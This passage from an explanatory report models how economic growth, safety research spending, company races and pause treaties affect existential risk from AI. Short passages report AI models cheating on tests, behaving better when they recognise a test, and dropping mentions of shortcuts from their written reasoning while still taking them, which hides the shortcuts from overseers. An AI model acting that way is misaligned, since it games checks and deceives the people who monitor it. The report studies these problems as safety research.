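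Civil wars in farming countries differ greatly from a war between nuclear powers. The United States and China, for example, are unlikely to fight because of a bad harvest. Growth could ease tension between them if it came from trade that both wanted to keep. It could also make tension worse, because a country that becomes 10 percent richer can spend 10 percent more on weapons without devoting a larger share of its income to them. If one country grows faster than the other, the slower one may fear falling behind and take more risks with AI.

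Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of existential risk. Even if faster growth made such a war 5 percent less likely, which would be a large effect, it would remove only about 0.5 percent of existential risk, and this is a rough upper limit. For instance, a total risk of 10 percent would fall to 9.95 percent.

### Do recessions make people ignore distant dangers?

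Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, because in both cases people have to give something up now to avoid harm later. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, studied American attitudes around the time of the 2008 recession. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". This effect varied with the state's political leanings. In California, when a county's unemployment rate rose, fewer of its residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. National surveys showed a similar pattern.

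These findings fit the AI case better than the other evidence on growth and politics, because they come from a country that builds frontier AI and concern attitudes that can change within months. They also suggest that a sudden rise in unemployment matters in a way that Friedman's theory, which deals with decades, doesn't cover.

But people who search less for a topic haven't necessarily changed their minds about it, and worried voters don't always get the policies they want. A recession may also affect views of AI differently from views of the climate. Few people blame global warming for losing their jobs, but if companies used a recession to replace workers with AI, unemployment could increase support for limits on AI. Anger over lost jobs might produce strict domestic rules while making voters less willing to accept an agreement with a foreign rival.

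### How much applies to the countries that build frontier AI

Studies of income and democracy usually count every country equally, so the United States and China are two cases out of about 150. Nearly all the evidence comes from countries that will have little influence over frontier AI.

The United States has little left to gain on these measures. Treisman estimates that a democracy with an income of $2,000 per person has almost no chance of surviving the next twenty years, while one with $10,000 is almost certain to survive. American income passed that level long ago. Some of the studies Treisman reviews also correct for the fact that the most democratic countries are already at the top of the scale, where further improvement would not show up.

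China's income is in a range where growth might still affect its politics. Treisman finds only three kinds of country with incomes above about $25,000 per person: established democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. In 2016, China was still below $15,000, a level at which authoritarian government is common. If the pattern holds, China will face more pressure to liberalize as it gets richer. But it could also become an exception.

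A high democracy score also does not guarantee good decisions about AI. Elections can remove a reckless leader, and a free press can expose a safety failure, but voters can also demand cheap AI services or victory over a rival. AI risk depends on whether governments listen to warnings, keep agreements and make sacrifices now to avoid a catastrophe later, and an index of political rights does not directly measure any of these.

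### When growth depends on AI

Growth could also make governments worse at controlling AI if the growth comes from AI itself. The Federal Reserve economists attribute 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent US growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI investment. A president who supported a strict limit on AI would have to justify the lost growth to voters, and a falling stock market could make that harder.

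Faster growth in the rest of the economy would make the same limit easier to defend. If everything except AI had grown by one percentage point more, the economy would have grown by almost 2.4 percent even without AI's contribution, which is faster than it actually grew. General growth can therefore make governments less dependent on AI, whereas growth from AI makes them more dependent. Stagnation elsewhere could be especially dangerous because AI would then be the only source of growth.

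American politics shows some signs of this pressure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. That August, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. The Trump administration also exempted AI hardware from most of its tariffs, which fits the same pattern.

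These examples don't isolate the effect of growth. Rivalry with China gives the government another reason to favor AI companies, and the companies would lobby against costly rules in any economy. The economic argument also doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although AI investment was already booming.

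### What one percentage point could do

If growth in the United States and China were one percentage point higher for the next three years, both countries would end up about 3 percent richer. Treisman's five-year estimate implies that China's chance of adopting competitive elections over the following five years would rise by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. American democracy would hardly change. The evidence on recessions suggests that Americans might pay slightly more attention to distant dangers, but we can't use it to estimate the effect on laws. If the extra growth came from AI, greater dependence on the AI industry could easily outweigh these effects.

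Nobody has measured how growth affects the quality of AI policy, so any overall figure is a guess. A generous guess is that the extra percentage point of growth changes the chance of a strong common rule for AI developers by two percentage points, up or down. If the rule would remove 8 percentage points of AI risk, as in the invented example at the start, AI risk would change by 0.16 points in either direction. Broadly shared growth outside AI probably lowers the risk slightly, and growth that depends on AI probably raises it.

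The true effect could be several times larger if the economy changed sharply at a decisive moment. A recession just before a close election could replace one government with another that has a very different AI policy. But voters tend to punish whoever is in office, whether careful or reckless about AI, so even a large effect of this kind has no predictable direction.

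## How much safety research can lower the risk

Growth affects AI risk through several intermediate steps, such as budgets and elections, and its effect can weaken or reverse at each one. Safety research affects the hazard rate directly. The economist Li Gan (2026) models how much this research could lower the risk during the takeoff period that follows automated coding in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model uses the same scenario as Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

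### How the model works

A company in the model divides its computing power among three uses:

capability share + safety share + customer share = 1.

At full speed, the company's computing power is split 50, 5 and 45 percent. The total doubles every six months, but a larger share for safety still has to come from customers or capability research.

Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, at

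speed of progress = research ability of the current model × √(computing power for capability research).

With the same computing power, the model at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the one at the start. Halving the capability share cuts the speed by 29 percent at any given date and capability, because speed is proportional to the square root of that share. Development then takes 22 months instead of 18.

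Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)).

The bracket equals 1 when safety gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated computing power, since a company also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half comes from the computing power devoted to safety, which has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only a fifth, and devoting all computing power to safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

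Knowledge then lowers the hazard rate:

hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Knowledge reduces state risk and transition risk by the same proportion. Each month of research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. After 18 months, S is 18 × 0.086 = 1.55, and e^(−1.55) is 0.21. The final model is therefore about a fifth as dangerous as it would be if the company had learned nothing.

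Cumulative risk over the 18 months is 1.386, which gives the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that the same models would have a 99.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if there were no safety knowledge. In this scenario, then, ordinary safety research has a large effect even before anyone spends more on it.

### Where the scenario gets its numbers

The 75 percent figure is a judgment, not an estimate from data. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively proposes ways to slow AI development in the United States. The group wrote it a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

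The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training stronger models.

A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

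Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The newest models then couldn't speed up or sabotage the development of their successors.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk, if governments can run it competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, say, 1 percent a month. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. A 1 percent cap would be extremely loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors to keep them low.

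The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that such a system would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan uses the 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is. The calculation treats the whole system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power does not grow. Each month of the pause adds 0.086 to S, a value chosen to produce the 40 percent. The full pause adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03, which lowers the later cumulative risk from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018 to the risk, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

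The model's conclusions about the value of safety research therefore rest on two round numbers that the AI Futures Project offered as an illustration. Gan also attributes to research all the benefits of a system that would work partly in other ways, such as by making companies withdraw dangerous models. If those other ways account for much of the fall to 40 percent, the model overstates how productive research is.

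### What more computing power buys

In the main example, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the company keeps its allocation constant, this lets it put 14.8 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. In that case, the company starts with over a third of its computing power in safety research and reduces that share to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level.

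Many people think 75 percent is far too high, so Gan repeats the calculation with lower starting points.

| At full speed | Constant safety share | More safety work early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Doing the safety work early cuts cumulative risk by just under half in every row. This proportional cut is a more useful summary than the 24-percentage-point fall in the top row, which depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. The proportional cut still depends on the assumed productivity, because Gan keeps the proportional effect of the 12-month pause the same throughout.

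Further increases in spending reduce the risk by less. Tripling the budget lowers the probability from 75 to 36 percent, while six times the budget lowers it to 30 percent. By then customers have little computing power left to give up. Taking some computing power from capability research as well lowers the probability from 30 to 21 percent.

Moving computing power from capability research to safety slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model. This removes about 25 percent more cumulative risk than taking the same amount of computing power from customers, but it makes customers wait longer for better services. At the 11.5 percent budget, cutting capability research as well would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

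If capability research uses more than 64 percent of the company's computing power, the resources for more safety work should come from capability research, because slowing it then causes little delay. Gan reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes free users and internal work as well as research, so capability research may not exceed 64 percent, but the figure suggests that Anthropic should make room for more safety work by slowing capability research.

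The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan's main example about timing and would rather gain time late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best time to begin the pause moves from the first day to month nine. Starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately, so under these assumptions having the pause matters much more than when it starts.

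### If safety research is less productive

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tries other values for its productivity. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under two policies. One raises the safety share by reducing the customer share and leaves the pace of development unchanged. The other sets minimum shares for safety and customers, which delays development by up to a year. The probability at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

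| Productivity of safety research | Larger safety share | Minimum shares with delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A quarter of the assumed value | 68% | 60% |
| Half | 60% | 40% |
| The assumed value | 46% | 16% |
| One and a half times | 34% | 7% |

Slowing development makes catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. But the same delay is extremely valuable if research is as productive as Gan assumes. The range from 80 to 16 percent comes entirely from different assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

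The productivity of safety research also determines whether a government can keep a strict limit on risk without falling too far behind a foreign rival. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, together with a promise to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the limit, so it would have to be halved almost six times. Even with all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The government has at most 30 months, so safety research must be at least 57 percent (17/30) as productive as assumed. Below that, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the limit on delay.

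Gan finds a policy that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, or to 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed. But customers receive no AI services for 30 months, which no company would choose and few governments would impose. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

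A limit on monthly risk can backfire when research is unproductive. If research is half as productive as assumed, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the limit falls 25 months behind. The probability of catastrophe rises by almost 7 percentage points, because the extra months add more risk than the company avoids by making each month safer.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that surpasses every expert and remains under control can help align its successors. If the final AI model stays as dangerous as it was on the last day, and the danger fades only as knowledge grows, Gan finds that catastrophe is almost certain at full speed, with a probability of over 99 percent even at a safety share of 14.5 percent. Gan's results change much less if safety research also speeds up capabilities, which is a common worry. If a fifth of the computing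 power for safety also advances capability, the larger safety share in the table lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points instead of 29.

### What tests of real models can show

Companies can count how often their models misbehave, but they can't observe how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In December 2026 tests by the security company Gray Swan, one frontier model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and another in over 60 percent.

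Both models were developed in the same world economy, so its growth rate can't explain a difference of more than 75-fold between them. The most likely explanation is that developers made different choices about each model, such as what to reward in training and how much misbehavior to accept before release. If so, methods that some developers already have could bring large improvements.

We can't tell from the results which choices mattered, or how much of the difference came from safety research. The models may also differ in size, age and ability. Without knowing how much safety work went into each one, we can't use their cheating rates to estimate how productive that work was.

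The link between cheating and catastrophe is even less certain. If the hazard rate were proportional to the rate of cheating, a 75-fold reduction in cheating would halve the hazard rate more than six times, enough to bring the state risk of Gan's final model below the limit. But a model that takes a shortcut on a programming task may have no tendency to seek power, and a model that almost never cheats might still do something disastrous in a situation unlike any test. A model may also behave better because it recognizes the test. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, a million runs would include 8,000 with cheating, and the danger may depend mostly on the few runs in which a very capable system has access to something important.

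A safety metric can also improve while the model becomes harder to supervise. Developers read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. In October 2026 Google described a case in which penalizing this reasoning produced a misleading improvement. A model penalized for writing about shortcuts can stop mentioning them but still take them.

Suppose a model mentions 60 percent fewer shortcuts but takes as many as before. An assessor who mistook this for a fall in the hazard rate would record a gain of 0.92 in safety knowledge, equal to more than ten months of research at Gan's assumed rate. A government that used such measurements to set its limits might let a company speed up just as the company's model was disclosing fewer of its shortcuts. Research into better measurements may therefore be worth more than its direct effect on any model, because it keeps developers from relying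 on safety that doesn't exist.

### How much to spend

Society has to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk before anyone knows how well the spending works. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

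US policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of output a year if the money could remove the whole risk.

To allow for money that achieves less, Jones uses the rule

share spent on safety / share left for consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

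Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. If effectiveness is 0.1, the risk is 0.1 percent and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product of the three is 0.1 × 0.001 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its output on safety.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The risk without any spending ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could eliminate ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2 to 10 percent increased the average to 21 percent of output. None of these figures include any value for future generations.

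The zeros show how much the best level of spending depends on how effective that spending is. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If any one of these three numbers were a fifth as large, the best choice would be to spend nothing. Jones chose the ranges for the simulations, so the 65 percent depends on those ranges and isn't evidence that safety spending works. Jones says he can't give the exact right number (Gilson 2026).

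One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*. Actual spending on AI safety is far lower, though any figure for it is rough. The EA Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* puts the shortfall at a factor of more than 1,000, which implies spending of less than $300 million. The field's 600 or so full-time researchers would cost a similar amount, $180 million a year, if each worked 2,000 hours at $150 an hour.

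That calculation leaves out computing power, which is now probably the larger expense. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter. If 73 percent of that went to research, a share that is probably too high, its safety work used about $240 million of computing power in the quarter, or about $1 billion a year at that rate. The whole industry may therefore spend a few billion dollars a year on safety, around 1 percent of the $300 billion.

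Spending a hundred times as much on safety research would be hard to do well. If the number of full-time safety workers keeps growing by 21 percent a year, it will take 24 years to increase a hundredfold. Much of the new money would have to go to computing power and AI agents, which can't yet replace human judgment about what to test. A commenter on the EA Forum post feared that even $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

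The change in Gan's main example would be much cheaper. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent at a company with Anthropic's mid-2026 computing budget would cost about $2.2 billion a year in computing power. Doing so at five such companies would cost $11 billion a year, and the cost would rise quickly as their computing power grew. Under Gan's assumptions, the larger safety share could remove up to half of cumulative risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the change would achieve far less, but it might still be a better use of money than most policies that act on AI risk through economic growth.

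Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should pay for safety research. Raising $11 billion would take about 1.5 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, while raising $300 billion would take about 40 percent. A tax of 40 percent would also slow data center construction, so it would change AI risk even if the research it paid for achieved nothing.

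## How competition and common rules change the risk

The companies that would have to pay for more safety research also compete with one another. The first to build powerful AI gets most of the reward, but everyone shares the danger, so each company has a reason to take more risk than the companies would choose if they decided together.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a simple game. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

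Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points, however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 under three assumptions about what the teams know.

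| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. Less obviously, so does more information about capabilities, because teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to gamble. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

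In some cases, however, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams have a 78 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67 percent when each also knows the other's. Extra teams can also make the race safer if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

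### What a common rule could do

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and the model does not track time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing companies into the takeoff model described in the previous section. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while safety research gets 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps its business and one also wins a prize, which makes up half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

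Gan compares this race with a common rule, here a single research share for every company, set to maximize their combined value.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

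The common rule almost stops capability research, so further progress comes mostly from the growing stock of chips. AI then arrives more than four years later, a delay that would be very hard to defend politically. A rule that can delay AI by only one year achieves much less.

The companies themselves would gain from the full rule. It raises their chance of survival from 25 to 94 percent, and each company's expected value more than triples, even after discounting the later arrival at 3 percent a year. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, expected value rises by only about a fifth.

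Yet no company would keep to the rule voluntarily. Acting together, the companies would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.0025 of cumulative risk, because waiting a month lowers their value by 0.25 percent. A racing company would require a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 offsets the same loss from waiting, 0.005 arises because each company ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

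### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The contest's share of the added risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. If speed no longer affects the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If companies instead first count all the danger their own research creates, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

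The law and the test described at the start, which worked only together, raised the same problem. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will wait only for a fall in risk three times as large as a company that counts all the harm would require, whatever its reason for hurrying. The prize therefore gives it three times as strong an incentive to hurry. If the race carries a 25 percent risk, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent.

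Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth in the AI industry. Gan chose the value that makes racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, the share assumed in the AI Futures Project's scenario. So the model isn't evidence that companies will race this hard. It does suggest that if they do, impatience and disregard for others don't fully explain it.

The outcome of the race depends heavily on how much a head start matters and on the number of companies. If a head start matters half as much, the risk is 49 percent, and if it matters twice as much, the risk is 81 percent. With two companies the risk is 53 percent, while with four or five, capability research reaches its upper limit and the risk rises to 81 percent.

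### When only one company slows down

Suppose one company adopts the research share set by the common rule, while its two rivals are not bound by it. The rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved when the rule binds all three companies.

Even that gain comes mostly from the careful company's own restraint. Each company causes a third of the danger in the model, so the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not responded. Their response lowers it by only about four more points.

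*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a more hopeful result, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. In the paper's model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the value of an ordinary AI business, and by speeding up if it is small. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize worth three times such a business. Gan assumes a prize of exactly that size, so the model gives little reason to expect rivals to follow a good example.

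### Where Gan's model stops working

Under some assumptions, no value of a head start makes companies settle on a 50 percent research share:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- The 12-month pause used to measure the productivity of safety research leaves a risk above about 49 percent.
- State risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

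These limits exclude many views that people hold. In the AI Futures Project's published forecasts, the median takeoff length ranges from 9 to 18 months. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 or 10 percent, which is below the limit.

The race remains even when the model fails to fit. With a nine-month takeoff period and a head start worth as much as before, companies put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 77 percent. A common rule still lowers it to about 10 percent. When the risk of catastrophe is low, impatience and disregard for others are enough to push companies past the 50 percent share, so the contest doesn't explain why they exceed it. A rule also has much less risk to remove in that case.

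The common rule also depends on productive safety research. If that research achieved nothing, the companies would choose not to slow down even if they decided together.

### When companies slow down without a law

Profit-seeking rivals may sometimes restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, while a racing company advances at speed 1. Danger begins only when the leading company gets ahead of safety. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

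What happens depends on the hazard rate compared with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α.

Here α is how fast a company's profit grows as its own AI improves, and β is how fast it shrinks as the rival's AI improves. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both companies race, because they earn more that way even when they race together. Above 1, a company gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, so the race can't be permanent. Between the cutoffs, companies may race or keep pace with safety, and either pattern can persist once both expect it.

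Institutions could matter most in that middle range. Both companies would rather keep pace with safety, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. An agreement would mainly have to change what each company expects the other to do, which is much easier than forcing them to act against their interests.

Faster safety research can also stop the race. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a constant hazard of 0.45, which previously guaranteed a race, now rules out a permanent one. In Gan's model, better safety research still lowers the risk, but it makes companies race harder. A 25 percent increase in its productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent.

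Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its strongest model for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, companies keep pace with safety only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually adds danger, but the teams in their model can't react to what they learn, so they learn only how close the race is. Real companies can react, which favors openness as long as each would respond to restraint with restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each company wants to stop only if the other does, and they can end up in a war of attrition when monitoring is imperfect and stopping is irreversible.

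Not everyone agrees that great danger stops a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which companies rush to deploy AI although they expect to lose by it. If the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike, each company expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so the size of that loss deters nobody. The disagreement is about whether one company's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, which it hardly does if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway.

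*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead competing companies to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also delay AI, because companies may wait to learn from a rival's experiments without paying for them.

### When more money makes AI safer

The number of competitors may determine whether wealth raises or lowers AI risk. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Every company prefers a slower race, but as more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed.

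The model has a critical market size below which building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people, is worth the risk to the company that builds it. Above that size, AGI has negative expected value, but companies race to build it anyway. UChicago Harris explains that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

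Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety in a market with few companies, because developers can then pursue both speed and safety. It follows that they raise the risk in a market above the critical size. A likely reason is that when AGI has negative expected value, a company's restraint is useful mainly because it postpones the danger. Rivals with more resources will reach AGI soon anyway, so restraint postpones the danger only a little and speed becomes more attractive.

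Suppose, as an invented example, that every company's budget doubles from 100 to 200. In a market of two companies, each might raise its safety spending from 40 to 90, while in a market of ten, each might cut it from 15 to 10. Development would speed up in both markets, but only the market of ten would become more dangerous. Economic growth that enlarges AI budgets could therefore lower or raise the risk at each level of capability, depending on competition policy.

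It is hard to say whether the industry is now above or below the critical size. Some company leaders warn publicly about catastrophe while investing billions in AI, which is consistent with a market above that size. But they might simply believe that their own company is safer than the others.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, combines Jones's model, in which people stop using dangerous AI once they are rich enough, with Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. As in Jones's example, a single planner stops using AI after 40 years, with a 67 percent chance of survival. When there are two rivals with moderate enmity and one has a small lead, the leader has to use AI for 139 years to discourage the follower, and the chance of survival is about 25 percent. If the lead is twice as large, the leader can follow the planner's policy and still win.

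If everyone started 10 percent richer, the rivals would stop about one year earlier, which would remove about 0.01 of cumulative risk. Ending the race would remove about 1.0, a hundred times as much. This ratio depends on the size of the lead and the enmity, and Currie chose those values mostly to explore the model. If the lead is large enough, rivalry adds no danger, so ending the race would not reduce the risk.

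A larger lead is safer here because the follower gives up more easily. Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also treats the follower as the problem. But a policy that widened one company's lead would help only if that company then used the lead to slow down.

### Why growing computing power strains a treaty

A rule that binds only American companies does not restrict foreign ones, so *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two rival countries could keep up a pause in AI development. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

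If both countries pause, the gap between their systems stays fixed, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power to cheat with. If the follower starts cheating after one year of the pause, it could catch up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months.

In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a kept agreement, 3.2 from cheating without being stopped in time, and 1 from an open race. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. This is less than 2.5 if p is above 32 percent, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. But the less time they have, the more intensively they must search to reach 32 percent. The agreement breaks down once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, because the necessary inspections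 then cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | not at all |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. An agreement would then work only if a party that cheated needed a much bigger lead to gain a decisive advantage.

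The paper has no evidence for how much countries value control over AI, so its dates are only illustrations. The underlying problem is more certain, since it arises whenever chips accumulate during a pause. A treaty that also limited new chips would last longer. General economic growth hardly affects how long an agreement lasts. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so 10 percent more of it would end the agreement only about 25 days sooner.

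How much a successful pause reduces risk depends on when the danger ends. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A two-year pause by both lowers it to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only to 79 percent.

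### What current rules require

None of the main rules adopted by late 2026 limits the pace of AI development.

| Rule | Main requirements | Legally binding? | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | None |
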